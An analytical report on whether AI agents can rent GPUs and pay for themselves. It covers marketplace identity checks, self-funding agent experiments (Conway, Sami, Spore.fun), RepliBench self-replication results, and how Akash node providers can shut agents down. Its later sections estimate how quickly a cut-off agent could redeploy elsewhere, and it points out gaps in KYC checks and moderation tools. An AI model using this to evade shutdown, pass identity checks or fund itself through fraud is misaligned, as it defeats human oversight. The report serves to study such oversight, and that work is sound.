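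The article advertises anonymous interactions for Agent1's users but doesn't say whose account pays for the GPUs. The account most likely belongs to the business behind the assistant. Dispersed's terms bar customers from giving third parties access without the network's consent, and a separate agreement for node providers mentions clients who come through other companies' services. If an anonymous person's agent rented GPUs through such a company, Dispersed would know which company it was, and authorities could ask that company about the person.

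It is unclear how thoroughly anyone checks these identities. In the node provider agreement, effective 6 May 2026, Dispersed (2026) warns that nobody claims to have vetted the customers and that some may be "bad actors". Under the user terms that followed two weeks later, all customers are subject to KYC verification. The rules may have changed in between, but it seems more likely that the warning exists to protect the Foundation from lawsuits, because the user terms contain the same contradiction about node providers. One clause disclaims any vetting of them, and another promises reasonable efforts at background checks. The Foundation also doesn't have to ask for supporting documents, so a customer's KYC could amount to filling in a form, and a false name might pass.

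If the network or the node provider suspects unauthorised use of a machine, either can suspend access immediately at its sole discretion. The network can also end any job at any time, though it refunds the customer if it had no cause. The Foundation reserves the right to pass data to law enforcement, and customers must comply with sanctions and export controls, including restrictions on AI computing.

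The Foundation has similar control over the supply of machines. Node providers may connect only after it approves them from a waitlist. To join the waitlist, they submit an application with a benchmark and an internet speed test, according to Render Network's *Render Compute Network GPU Compute Node Waitlist FAQ*. Each provider then registers its machine with an API key, as described in Dispersed's *Quick Start Guide for Node Operators*. Under their agreement, providers must monitor what customers do on their machines, but may not copy or keep any of a job's data or network traffic. A provider who noticed a suspicious agent could cut it off, but might have little evidence to hand over afterwards.

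### Wallet logins and company marketplaces

Some services advertise access without a conventional account. ASI:Cloud sells GPU time and access to open models. CUDOS, the computing network behind it, promotes it as "permissionless", with a wallet login, no identity checks (KYC) and $20 in free credits. A wallet login involves signing a message with the wallet's private key, which an agent can do by itself. In November 2025, CUDOS reported more than 1,000 users of the service's models but did not say whether any were agents.

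A wallet login probably still creates a customer record. CUDOS describes user profiles with activity logs and support for several wallets on Intercloud, another of its services. The operator of such a website can block a wallet address, but this does little against a customer who has others. The announcement of ASI:Cloud doesn't name the company that customers contract with or explain who may suspend them. Marketing is therefore the only evidence that no KYC applies, and the seller is harder to assess than io.net or Dispersed.

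OctaSpace, a GPU marketplace, states in its *Terms & Conditions* (2026) that anyone who connects a wallet agrees to a binding contract. OctaSpace can use the contract to justify closing the account, but to sue over a breach, it would have to find the person behind the wallet.

Vast.ai, a company that runs a marketplace for more than 20,000 GPUs in over 40 data centres, makes much the same promise as io.net, but the rental steps it describes don't use a blockchain. Its home page, *Rent GPUs*, describes infrastructure on which agents "autonomously design, procure, and optimize their own compute". According to the same page, the customer first adds at least $5 in credit and gets an API key from the console. Agents then use the same programming interface as human developers, so Vast.ai may not be able to tell from a request whether a person, a script or an agent sent it.

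Hyperbolic, another GPU service, works the same way. According to Hyperbolic's *Getting Started*, a customer must open an account, verify an email address and add at least $5 before renting a machine. For an agent, these company marketplaces differ little from io.net. They all automate the rental after sign-up and ask for modest proof of identity, and the company can cancel the key.

### Ordinary clouds let agents sign up too

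Conventional cloud companies have started to automate opening an account, the step that io.net's documentation leaves to the customer. On 30 April 2026, Cloudflare (2026) announced that agents could open Cloudflare accounts for their users, start paid subscriptions, buy domain names and put software online. The scheme uses a protocol that Cloudflare designed with Stripe, and Stripe was offering it as an open beta.

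The user first logs in to Stripe. When the agent picks a Cloudflare service, Stripe confirms the user's identity to Cloudflare, which opens an account and gives the agent an API token. A user who already has an account must instead grant the agent access to it. Stripe also sends Cloudflare a payment token, so Cloudflare can charge the user without the agent seeing any card details. By default, the agent can spend at most $100 a month with each provider.

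A person only has to accept Cloudflare's terms and, if the Stripe account has no payment method, add one when the agent asks. The agent does more of the sign-up than it does on io.net, yet the seller has a better idea of who is responsible, because the new account is tied to an existing Stripe customer. A company can therefore automate sign-up without hiding the customer's identity.

Cloudflare lets any platform with signed-in users vouch for an identity in place of Stripe, so the identity is only as reliable as that platform. A platform that accepts anyone with an email address would tell Cloudflare much less than Stripe does. An investigator would then have to go through two companies to find the operator, though either company could cut the agent off.

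Claw Times reports that General Compute, a Californian company that sells answers from AI models, planned to let agents sign up and create API keys by themselves, with general availability due on 15 May 2026. The report is a brief news item published before the launch, so it is weak evidence that agents can do this in practice. If the report is right, an agent could become a customer without a person's help, but the seller would still be an identifiable company.

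The table compares six of these services. On the marketplaces, the machine's owner can also stop a rental by switching the machine off. "Inferred" marks a power that is not stated in the source but follows from how the service works.

| Service | Identity required | Contracting company | Means of payment | Who can end the rental | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| io.net Agent Cloud | Email or third-party login, then an API key | io.net, inc., according to its 2023 privacy policy | USDC or card, converted into credits | The account holder; io.net (inferred) | Documentation |
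| Render, for rendering | Not stated | OTOY, for the largest service (inferred) | Ordinary money or RENDER | OTOY, for jobs through its service (inferred) | Documentation |
| Dispersed | Legal name, email, nationality and home address | Render Network Foundation, Cayman Islands | Card, gift card or similar | The user, the node provider or the network | Documentation (terms of service) |
| ASI:Cloud | Wallet login, with no KYC | Not stated | Free credits, then cryptocurrency | Whoever runs the login (inferred) | Marketing only |
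| Vast.ai | An account with an API key | Vast.ai (inferred) | Prepaid credit, from $5 | The account holder or Vast.ai (inferred) | Marketing, with basic set-up steps |
| Cloudflare, through Stripe | Stripe login and acceptance of Cloudflare's terms | Cloudflare | Stripe payment token, with a default limit of $100 a month | The account holder or Cloudflare (inferred) | Company announcement with technical details |

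## Has any agent earned enough to pay for its own compute?

There is no known audited case of an agent that covered its computing costs for long with what customers paid for its work. Several agents have paid for their own computing for weeks or months, but mostly with money from their creators or from people speculating on a crypto token.

An agent's source of money affects how it can be stopped. If a sponsor funds the agent, it will stop running soon after the sponsor stops paying, once its balance and any prepaid leases run out.

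### The survival condition

An agent can meet the break-even condition that Qu and colleagues give and still run out of money, because it pays for computing every day but may only get paid now and then. Its balance must also stay at or above zero on every day $t$:

$$B_t = B_0 + \sum_{s=1}^{t} (R_s - C_s) \geq 0$$

Here $B_0$ is the money the agent starts with, $R_s$ is its income on day $s$, and $C_s$ is its costs that day. An agent that costs $27 a day and receives $1,000 every 30 days earns more than it spends, but it must start with about $810 to reach its first payday. The agent described on Manifund had 21.5 USDC, which gave it roughly two days to find a customer.

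Qu and colleagues argue that an agent doesn't have to be profitable all the time and could support itself through a narrow line of work or occasional good periods. This is more plausible if the agent can spend less when it isn't earning, which depends on how it buys compute.

### Two monthly budgets

An agent on a small server spends most of its money on its language model. Qu and colleagues cite a figure from the Chinese company MiniMax, which reported that its M2.5 model costs about $1 an hour to run in certain configurations, or $720 for 30 days of continuous work. A Hetzner server adds about $5, according to OpenClaw. Hosts that charge by the hour can cost much more. CodeSandbox lists a machine with 4 GB of memory at $0.1486 an hour, or $107 for 30 days.

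An agent that rents a GPU full time doesn't need a separate server or inference provider. Renting an H100 at Akash's advertised price costs about $958 for 30 days.

Each budget in the table includes an assumed $20 for outside tools and transaction fees. Failed attempts are assumed to add 10% to the cost of buying answers. A failed attempt on a rented GPU wastes time but adds nothing to the bill, because the lease costs the same however busy the machine is.

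| Cost for 30 days | Small server, buying answers | GPU rented full time |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers | $720 | Included in the GPU |
| Server or GPU | $5 | $958 |
| Tools and transaction fees (assumed) | $20 | $20 |
| Failed attempts (assumed) | $72 | No extra charge |
| Total | $817 | $978 |
| Income needed per day | $27 | $33 |

The totals are similar, but only the first agent can easily reduce its bill. If it calls the model for one hour in ten, its costs fall to about $104 a month. The second agent pays $958 a month for its GPU even when it has no work, unless it ends the lease. A single H100 also has too little memory for the largest open-weight models, so the agent would have to use a smaller model or rent several GPUs. Renting a GPU full time makes sense mainly for an agent with enough paid work to keep the GPU busy.

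These totals could be very inaccurate for a particular agent. Qu and colleagues note that model prices are falling quickly, but that programs such as OpenClaw use a lot of text at each step. An agent that relies on the most capable commercial models could spend far more than $1 an hour.

### The Conway Automaton

In February 2026 Sigil Wen released the Conway Automaton, an open-source template for an agent that must cover its own running costs. Conway Research's *Automaton*, the project's public description, includes "No human operator required" in its definition of an automaton.

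A person starts the program and gives it a name, an initial instruction and the creator's wallet address. The program then generates its own Ethereum wallet and logs in with it to get an API key for Conway Cloud, which rents out Linux servers and sells AI model responses for stablecoins. Conway Research advertises that no human has to set up an account. A few days after the launch, Christopher noted in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (Bankless, 2026) that nobody had yet verified whether Conway Cloud could deliver this at scale.

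When the agent has enough credit, it uses a leading model and runs its scheduled checks often. As its balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model, runs the checks less often and drops less important tasks. When credit is nearly gone, it makes as few model calls as possible while it looks for income, and it stops if the balance reaches zero.

The creator can prevent this by adding money with a command included in the software, which gives $5 as the example. An automaton that has run for months may therefore never have earned anything. The creator can also read the agent's logs and has the right to audit every change it makes to its own code. An investigator who finds the creator would thus find someone who knows a lot about the agent and may be its main funder.

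#### What Wen disclosed about earnings

*Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), TBPN Digest's summary of an interview with Wen, gives his estimate that thousands of automatons were checking GitHub for new versions of the software. This suggests that many people had started one, but it doesn't show how many of the automatons made money.

Wen was vague about income. He said that agents with profitable methods, for example on the prediction market Polymarket, had the same reason as human traders to keep them secret. Keeping methods secret doesn't explain the lack of income totals, since a creator could share a wallet address and let others add up the payments on the public blockchain.

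Wen also described loading server credits $1,000 at a time, watching agents use them up within minutes, and maxing out his personal credit cards. He may have been giving the agents free computing or buying capacity that they later paid for. Either way, his credit kept the service going, at least for a while. Heavy server use under these conditions is evidence of demand for computing, but it is little evidence of whether the agents could afford it.

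#### Who supplied the machines

Wen wrote on the project page that he had bought more bare-metal servers (whole physical machines) to expand Conway Cloud. TBPN Digest found no announced company or outside funding behind the project, but Wen was paying for the computers that ran agents supposedly free of any operator.

The agent's code is open, but according to OKX's *Conway's "Autonomous AI" Experiment*, an unsigned analysis on the crypto exchange's website, it depends on closed servers run by Conway that handle access to models, keep the accounts and verify payments. The project's code supports this, because it includes a client for Conway's credit and payment system. Conway could therefore probably refuse an agent's requests however much money is in its wallet.

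Conway Cloud depends on other suppliers. It advertised models including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, which run only on servers controlled by their developers or approved cloud partners. If one of these suppliers cancelled Conway's access, every automaton using that supplier's models would lose them at once. An automaton could switch to an open-weight model such as Kimi K2.5, which Conway also offered.

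Christopher reports that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objects to the whole project because he thinks it is a mistake to build agents that lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI. Wen argues that it is safer to build such agents in public, where people can watch them develop. The public can read the agent's code, but the accounts that would show whether agents support themselves are on Conway's closed servers.

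### Agents that published their accounts

A few agents on Conway Cloud and elsewhere have left some record of their finances. The records are mostly posts the agents wrote themselves, so they are weak evidence, but they are fairly consistent.

*Surviving as an AI Agent*, a post by Tiphis, describes an agent called Fortune Cat that had run on Conway Cloud for more than 230 hours and had about $7.61 of credit left. It had taken about 160 turns, or one every 86 minutes, so it probably cost much less than $1 an hour. It had also started 371 short-lived worker agents, all of which had stopped. The post ends with a request for tips and lists "Revenue Models That Actually Work", starting with articles that attract tips, but it gives no income figures for any of them.

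An agent called Sami has a clearer record. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* reports that a Japanese research team gave six agents $600 each and no further instructions, and that only Sami survived. A less flattering account, *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, comes from samiopenlife, which appears to be the agent's own blog. According to that post, Sami had a budget of $30 a day and earned the entire $50 from one job, a bot it built for a client in its second week. Its later attempts, including about a month of publishing articles, earned nothing.

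At $30 a day, $600 lasts 20 days. If both accounts describe the same agent and the budget was real money, someone must have provided at least another $1,720 by day 79. Sami may have found more customers by the time Enterprise DNA called it self-employed, but its average income would have had to rise about 47-fold to cover its costs.

Sami completed the one job it was paid for, so its problem seems to have been finding customers. New freelancers often have this problem too, and a more capable model wouldn't necessarily solve it.

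build or die's *The Graveyard* lists 66 agents that have stopped, most of them because their deposits ran out. One had gone through 653 cycles of its loop and had just added a subscription form to a website. The list can't give a survival rate, because it leaves out agents that are still running. Some entries carry the label "user killed", so on this service at least, the people who started the agents could still stop them.

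### Spore.fun and money from meme coins

Spore.fun's agents came closest to paying for their own compute, although their money didn't come from selling work to customers. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala, the TEE rental network, launched the experiment on 25 December 2024. Each agent created a meme coin, a crypto token with no purpose beyond trading, and promoted it on X. The agent was meant to pay for its computing on Phala's machines with the proceeds.

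An agent whose coins reached a total market value of $500,000 could create offspring with slightly altered settings. An agent that didn't reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, had to shut itself down, and its remaining money went to a common fund.

*Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) studied the agents for four months, using 17,214 posts by the original agent, its transactions on the Solana blockchain, and interviews with two of the developers. The original agent's line produced two offspring in the second generation, six in the third, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By 18 May 2025, only the original agent was still running. Its wallet held $114,072, and its coins had a total market value of $1.1 million.

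The agent couldn't spend the $1.1 million, which was just the coin's price multiplied by the number of coins. But the $114,072 reserve, if it kept its value, would pay for the GPU budget above for almost ten years. One speculative success can therefore be enough to fund an agent for years without a steady income. Waiting for such an agent to run out of money isn't a realistic way to stop it, so someone has to act against the wallet or the machine.

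Hu and Rong don't publish the agents' computing bills, so it's unclear how much of the cost the coins covered. The buyers were betting that others would pay more for the coin later, rather than paying for a service, and the money came in during bursts of online excitement. Phala both developed the experiment and sold the computing, so the agents never had to persuade an independent supplier to accept them as customers.

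#### How much the developers intervened

Hu and Rong describe a good deal of human intervention in Spore.fun, although Phala advertises its agents as ones that "evolve without human intervention". Traders and bots known as snipers watched the agents' public wallets and bought up each new coin as soon as it launched, which left little for ordinary buyers. The snipers wiped out the first generation of launches. The developers responded by spreading the next launches over seven candidate coins, then wrote a more complicated random procedure when users complained. Hu and Rong call these patches crucial to the survival of later generations.

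The developers could also end any agent at will with a kill switch. This contradicts Hu and Long, who cite the same study for their claim that no human could stop the Spore.fun agents. Botao Amber Hu is an author of both papers.

X could restrict the agents' income. It limited each account to 2,400 posts a day, required a verified phone number for accounts using its developer tools, and could suspend bots it considered manipulative. An agent that lost its account would have kept its wallet and machine but lost its main way of finding buyers.

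Hu and Rong describe Terminal of Truths, an earlier chatbot created by Andy Ayrey, as another agent that raised money by attracting attention. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin, and a meme coin connected with it peaked at a value of $1 billion. Qu and colleagues conclude that most existing systems of this kind rely on one source of money, usually a meme coin, and that a change in a platform's policy could cut off that money.

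### Levangie Labs on Akash

Levangie Labs sells AI agents for running business operations, with clients in fields such as healthcare, law and property. Javed's *Why Levangie Labs Chose Akash to Power the First Semi-Autonomous AI Organization* describes how the company's agents rent their own computing. When an agent detects more work than its machines can handle, it requests more capacity through Akash's API. It gives up the extra machines when demand falls.

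This is evidence that agents can rent machines on Akash as part of a real business, although it comes from Akash's own marketing. Javed doesn't give the number of machines, their cost or how long the system has run. She also doesn't describe any agent with its own wallet or income. The clients presumably pay Levangie Labs, which pays for the computing. The company is an identifiable operator, and its agents are closer to automated purchasing software than to agents that fund themselves.

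The article's title calls the organisation "semi-autonomous", which fits the evidence better than the "truly autonomous" operations in its text.

| Agents | Money from a creator or sponsor | Token speculation | Human help | Documented earnings from work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conway automatons | Creators can add money; Wen bought server credits | None documented | Wen supplied the servers | No totals published |
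| Sami | $600, and apparently at least $1,720 more | None documented | Researchers set up the experiment | $50 in 79 days |
| Spore.fun | Amount not published | The main source | Developers changed how coins were launched | None |
| Levangie Labs' agents | The company's own funds (inferred) | None documented | The company runs the business | None for the agents themselves |

### Tests of earning money and buying compute

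Researchers can also test in controlled settings whether agents could support themselves. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) created RepliBench in 2025 to measure the skills an AI system would need to copy itself onto new computers. Its 20 tasks include passing financial services' know-your-customer (KYC) identity checks and buying compute from a cloud provider.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of these tasks, which cover four stages: obtaining a model's trained parameters, obtaining compute, copying the model onto it, and staying there. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. The strongest models did best at obtaining money and compute and worst at copying themselves and keeping their access.

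The 60% figure combines all 11 tasks, so it isn't a pass rate for identity checks. Still, if models could already complete some simplified checks in 2025, marketplaces that rely on KYC shouldn't assume that a sign-up form will keep out an agent acting alone. A check that matches a real document to a real person should be harder to pass.

AISI cautions that its tasks are easier than what an agent would face in the real world, where it would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. AISI thought 2025 models were unlikely to manage this, and it had seen no model try to copy itself without being told to.

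The tasks measure whether a model can buy a server, but they are weaker evidence of whether it can earn enough to pay for one every month. The Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test that Qu and colleagues cite, is a closer measure of earning ability. It tested agents on complete freelance projects, including 3D animation and architectural design, and the agent Manus produced acceptable work in only 2.5% of them. Models have improved greatly since both tests, so the scores are now a poor guide to what agents can do.

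The newer evidence comes from live experiments such as Conway and Sami. They are more realistic than RepliBench because the agents face real prices and must find real customers, but nobody has run them under controlled conditions or audited the results. Qu and colleagues point out that benchmarks rarely measure income and costs together, so a benchmark can count a task as a success even if the agent lost money on it.

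Luis Benavides wrote on LinkedIn about an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At that rate it would make about $857 in 30 days, slightly more than the $817 budget for a small server. But the figure covers only one week, and a website flooded with automated posts might soon lose its readers or advertising.

An agent could also earn money through crime. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent set up to maximise income may find that spam, phishing or fraud pays better than honest work, even if its developer never intended this. Such an agent would be unlikely to publish its accounts, so the lack of a public success story is weaker evidence that no criminal agent has paid for its own compute than that no honest one has.

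An agent needs little income by human standards. One customer who reliably paid $27 a day could cover the first budget, and current models can do many jobs worth more than that. Self-funding could therefore become common without another big advance in AI if agents find a dependable way to reach customers and collect payment.

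## What can a node provider do, and how long does an agent it cuts off stay down?

A node provider on Akash can normally end an agent's lease with one transaction, which also stops the agent's software on that machine. The agent keeps its unspent money. Based on Akash's published timings, an agent with funds and a prepared deployment could be running on another provider's machine within about three minutes. An agent that needs a scarce GPU may be down for hours, and one whose only wallet key was on the stopped machine may never come back.

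### What the node provider can see

Akash node providers manage their machines with Kubernetes, a system for running containers. Akash Network's *Lease Management* explains how a node provider lists the workloads on its machines, matches each one to a tenant's wallet address and opens the workload's manifest. An example manifest in Akash Network's older *Akash Provider FAQ and Guide* lists a public container image of the game Super Mario, the port it uses and the memory it needs.

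An agent's manifest may reveal less about its purpose, because it might list a popular program such as OpenClaw, which looks the same whether the agent is answering customers' emails or sending phishing messages. But on an ordinary lease, the machine's operating system has full access to the container's memory, according to Akash Network's *Confidential Compute*. A determined node provider could therefore find the agent's instructions, its API keys and its wallet's private key, if that key is on the machine.

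Bidding is automatic, so a node provider may have no reason to check what its machine is running until someone complains, such as a victim or the data centre that hosts the machine.

### Closing the lease

To end a lease, the node provider closes its own bid. It signs a transaction that identifies the tenant and the lease, and gives one of four reason codes:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 10000 | The workload or its environment is unstable |
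| 10001 | The node provider is retiring the machine as planned |
| 10002 | Unspecified |
| 10003 | The tenant did not send its manifest in time |

None of the codes covers abuse, a legal order or a breach of the node provider's rules. A node provider that removes an agent for sending phishing messages would probably use 10002 ("unspecified"), which is also the code in Akash Network's sample command. Akash Network's *Lease Termination Reasons* (2024) describes a project, completed in June 2026, that shows tenants why their leases closed. But other node providers can't tell from "unspecified" whether they should refuse the same tenant. Akash reserves codes 10000 to 19999 for node providers, so its developers could add one for abuse.

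After the lease closes, the node provider's software should remove the containers. Occasionally a communication fault prevents this and leaves what the older guide calls a "dangling deployment", in which the agent would still be running without paying. Akash Network tells node providers to check both the blockchain and the machine after closing a lease. Anyone who asks for a shutdown should ask for confirmation of both checks, since a closed lease on the blockchain doesn't prove that the agent has stopped.

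### What happens to the deposit

A node provider that closes a lease keeps what it has earned so far but can't take the rest of the tenant's deposit. It also gets back the deposit it made when bidding. Akash Network's *Bid Engine Service* lists that deposit as 0.5 AKT, or about 30 cents at early November's price.

The tenant's unspent money stays in escrow while the deployment is paused. According to the older guide, only the tenant can close the deployment and recover the money. The current specification, Akash Network's *Resource Reclamation*, keeps the pause and also lets the tenant reopen the deployment to new bids with a single transaction. If an agent deposited enough for 30 days on an H100 at Akash's advertised price and the node provider cut it off after 10 days, about 638 ACT would remain, enough for another 20 days at the same price.

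Someone still has to sign that transaction. The blockchain automatically posts a new order when a tenant closes its own lease, but not when the node provider closes it. If the agent's control loop and the only copy of its key were on the stopped machine, nobody can reopen the deployment or recover the deposit.

If the deployment reopens, a person or program elsewhere has access to the tenant's key. Investigators would know that the agent had help from outside the machine, possibly from an operator they could find. Overclock Labs controls the signing for Akash Console customers, so it could refuse to reopen their deployments.

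### Notice periods under AEP-82

Some node providers have agreed not to close a lease without notice. Akash calls this arrangement resource reclamation and specifies it in AEP-82. It was part of a network upgrade that Polkachu's *Prop 328* scheduled for 11 June 2026. Akash introduced it because sudden closures can destroy tenants' data when a node provider only wants to replace hardware or move a machine.

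A tenant can ask for a minimum notice period when it posts its order, and the blockchain rejects bids that offer less. A node provider can also offer a notice period that the tenant didn't request. The notice period can currently be anywhere from one hour to 30 days. Once the lease begins, the node provider has to send a notice transaction and wait for the agreed period before closing the lease. The tenant keeps paying the full price in the meantime and can leave at any time. If the deposit runs out, the lease ends immediately.

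The closure rules make no exception for abuse. A node provider that agreed to 30 days' notice and then discovered a phishing operation would have to keep the lease open for 30 more days, unless the tenant closed it or ran out of money. At the advertised H100 price, the node provider would receive about $958 during that time. The notice transaction is public and includes the deadline, so the tenant knows how long it has to move.

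Node providers don't offer notice periods by default. Akash Network's set-up guide, *Reclamation*, calls the period "a commitment" and warns that it applies to every bid the node provider makes. A node provider therefore can't offer long notice to a company it knows and none to an unknown wallet.

According to the guide, version 0.1.1 of Akash's standard command-line tool can't send the notice transaction, and the blockchain won't close the lease without it. A node provider that enabled notice periods but had only this tool couldn't close a lease that requires notice. Akash Network advises node providers not to enable the feature until they have another way to send the notice.

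### Switching off the machine anyway

A node provider bound by a notice period can still stop the container, block its network traffic or cut the power, because the blockchain can reject a transaction but can't keep a computer running.

The lease would remain open, however, and the escrow account would keep paying for a machine that was off, at $31.92 a day for the H100. Closing the lease properly stops the payments and preserves the agent's remaining money. The tenant can do this, but if nobody can sign for the tenant, the node provider could eventually receive the whole deposit.

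The node provider would also be charging for a service it had stopped supplying, so the tenant would have a fair complaint even if the shutdown was justified. The provider could reduce this problem by recording its reasons, closing the lease as soon as the notice period ended, and refunding any payments it received after the shutdown.

#### The effect on a node provider's rating

Closing leases may also harm a node provider's standing under a new verification scheme. Akash Network's *AEP-86* defines five levels, from Level 4 for unverified node providers to Level 0 for the most trusted. For the top two levels, at least 98% of a node provider's recent leases must have ended without the node provider terminating them:

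$$\text{completion rate} = \frac{N - N_p}{N} \geq 0.98$$

Here $N$ is the total number of leases in the period and $N_p$ is the number that the node provider ended. Removing a criminal counts the same as any other early closure. The rule applies once a node provider has at least 10 leases, and a provider with 10 to 49 would fail it after a single closure. With 50 leases, one closure gives exactly 98%, and a second gives 96%.

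The blockchain checks the rate when an auditor submits a new assessment, and assessments at these two levels last 90 days. A small node provider could therefore lose its rating at the next audit for removing an abusive agent. If it instead switched off the machine and let the tenant close the lease, the closure wouldn't count against it, so the formula as written penalizes an honest, recorded removal more than a quiet one.

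Node providers may not face this penalty yet. In AEP-86, the setting that makes the marketplace use the new ratings is off by default. Overclock Labs' *Prop 331*, a July 2026 request for support funding, describes provider verification as "now in production", but this could mean only that the software is live. The scheme also requires node providers at Level 2 and above to post a bond in AKT. Token holders can vote to take some of the bond if a provider misrepresents a machine, but that rule doesn't cover removing a tenant.

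The scheme should make node providers easier to reach. From Level 3 upwards, an auditor must verify who operates the machines and how to contact them. A person, and not an automatic reply, must then acknowledge messages within a set time:

| Level | Critical incident | Standard enquiry |
|---|---|---|
| 4, unverified | No deadline | No deadline |
| 3, identified | 72 hours | 7 days |
| 2, verified | 24 hours | 72 hours |
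| 1, established | 4 hours | 24 hours |
| 0, trusted | 1 hour | 4 hours |

The examples of critical incidents are outages, data loss, security breaches and network failures, so an outsider's report about a tenant's scam may count only as a standard enquiry. The deadlines also cover only acknowledging a report, so the node provider could take longer to investigate and act.

### Tools for refusing or removing tenants

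Akash's moderation tools are basic. In 2023, guidance for node providers included a script that checked their machines every five minutes for container images on a list of unwanted ones and closed any matching leases. The examples on the list were programs that pay users for sharing their internet connection, so a tenant running one would be selling the node provider's bandwidth.

The script could act only after a lease had begun, because the node provider doesn't receive the manifest until then. It also screened software by image name, which is a poor test for agents because a rule against OpenClaw would remove every OpenClaw user, including the harmless ones.

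Akash Network's *Operations*, an index of guides for node providers, still lists blocking container images as a lease management topic, but the current *Lease Management* guide doesn't explain how to do it. The guide warns node providers not to automate lease closures with the old program, and lists what a safe system would need: a separate signing key with limited powers, exact rules, a record of every transaction, and alerts. Large node providers can probably build this themselves, but someone renting out a few spare machines may not bother.

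*Provider Content Moderation* (Murty, 2024), also called AEP-38, proposes a more ambitious tool, a community database of known offensive applications, organised by region, which each node provider could change to suit its own policies. The proposal is still a draft of a few sentences, with an estimated completion date of 31 December 2026. Its stated purpose is to protect node providers and their brands. A provider worried about its reputation might refuse pornography but accept an agent that quietly commits fraud, so the database would need other categories to be useful against harmful agents.

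Node providers can already refuse particular tenants before a lease begins. figurestudios' *Designing price script guide* explains a check in Akash's standard pricing script, which downloads a list of approved wallet addresses, refreshes it if it is more than ten minutes old, and doesn't bid if the tenant's address is missing. The guide also suggests bidding only for tenants who already have active leases on the network. An approved list is harder to get around than a list of banned wallets, since an unknown address gets no bid. But it turns away honest new customers, so most node providers have a financial reason not to use one.

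There is no well-known public case of an Akash node provider removing an AI agent for its behavior. The examples in the 2023 script suggest that node providers had at least encountered tenants they wanted to remove. Removals may be more common than the public record shows, because the blockchain groups closures for abuse with others under "unspecified".

### What a trusted execution environment changes

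Running an agent in a trusted execution environment (TEE) makes it harder for a node provider to inspect. Akash introduced this option in July 2026 as "confidential compute". A tenant requests it by adding one line to its deployment file, and only node providers with suitable hardware can then bid. The container runs in a small virtual machine whose memory is encrypted by the processor.

The node provider still controls whether that virtual machine runs. In Akash Network's specification, *Confidential Compute via Kata Containers*, the node provider's software chooses the physical machine, starts the virtual machine and connects the GPU. Even the tenant's requests for attestation, a signed proof from the hardware that the program is in a genuine TEE, pass through the node provider. The specification does not change the marketplace's closure rules, so the node provider can still close the lease,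 subject to any notice period. It can also cut the power or the network connection.

The node provider would have to work out what the agent is doing from complaints and from what it can observe from outside, such as the amount of network traffic. It would probably still see the manifest, including any passwords the tenant put there, because Akash Network describes no separate encrypted route for sending it. Akash currently accepts only public container images for these leases, so an investigator can download and examine the same image, though the agent may have fetched more software after it started.

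Stopping a TEE can do more lasting damage than stopping an ordinary container. A container in a TEE keeps its temporary files in the virtual machine's memory, not on a disk, so they disappear when the machine stops. An agent that created its wallet key there and kept no copy elsewhere would lose access to its money. Investigators would also lose evidence, so they may want to get records from the agent's other suppliers before asking for a shutdown.

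#### How much protection Akash offers today

A funding proposal on Polkachu, a website that publishes Akash's governance votes, calls Akash the first decentralized cloud with "production-grade" TEE support. Akash's own user guide labels the feature experimental and warns that it may change without notice. Osuri, in *Confidential Compute Comes to Akash*, adds that capacity is at an early stage and that tenants may receive no bids. He also explains that requesting a TEE doesn't prove the tenant got one. The launch demonstration ran a small language model on a GPU but left out attestation.

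Osuri claims that even people with physical access to the machine can't access the data. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, is more cautious. It mentions recent physical attacks and argues that decentralized TEE networks are not yet secure enough to hold a billion dollars, because an attacker with the hardware may be able to compromise it. A well-equipped laboratory might therefore be able to extract an agent's secrets. An ordinary node provider probably couldn't, and wouldn't need to just to stop the agent.

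On io.net, a TEE would matter even less, because encrypting the agent's memory wouldn't stop the company from cancelling its API key.

### How quickly an agent could return

The time an agent stays down depends mainly on how quickly it can get another machine. Published timings from Akash Network, plus an assumed six seconds to post the order, put the whole process at between about one and three minutes:

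| Step | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Post the order | 6 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Receive bids | 30 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Confirm the lease | 6 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Start the containers | 30 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Total | 72 seconds | 192 seconds |

This estimate comes from documentation, not from tests of agents that lost their machines. It assumes that the tenant notices the closure immediately, has money and a deployment file ready, and can still sign transactions. It applies to an agent that runs a small control loop on the rented machine and buys model output from a company, because small servers without GPUs are easy to find. With a notice period, the tenant can move before the lease closes, which could shorten the interruption to almost nothing.

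An agent that runs its own model stays down longer, because the new machine also has to download the model. A 70-gigabyte model, about as large as one H100 can hold, takes 56 seconds to download at 10 gigabits per second and more than nine minutes at 1 gigabit per second.

The tenant may also be slow to notice. If a node provider cuts the power without closing the lease, the blockchain still shows the lease as active, and the failure looks like an ordinary outage. Akash Network advises tenants to wait 15 to 30 minutes in that situation before moving.

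#### Scarce GPUs

The table also assumes that a suitable machine is available, but Nanos, Nishball and Patel found that the wait for a GPU on Akash can run to hours. One reason, according to a summary listed alongside Murty's *AEP-51* (2024), is that users often receive no bids because the free GPUs are spread over several machines, or because the machine with enough GPUs has too little memory or too few processors. An agent that needs eight GPUs in one machine could fail to find them even if the network had dozens free.

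Akash is preparing to let buyers reserve GPUs at a fixed price for one or more calendar months, according to Bacudo (2026) in *Akash launches forward market for future GPU capacity*. A pilot for certified participants should begin in the first quarter of 2027, and wider access should follow in the second. If node providers sell much of their capacity this way, a tenant without a reservation will find fewer machines to move to at short notice.

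#### Lost data and lost keys

A closed lease can't be reopened, so an agent loses whatever it stored only on that machine. A new copy could start from the same container image but would lack the agent's memory of past work and its saved logins. It might also have to find its customers again, which, judging by Sami's record, seems to be the hardest part of earning money. If the wallet key is also lost, the new copy can't spend the old agent's money and needs a new sponsor.

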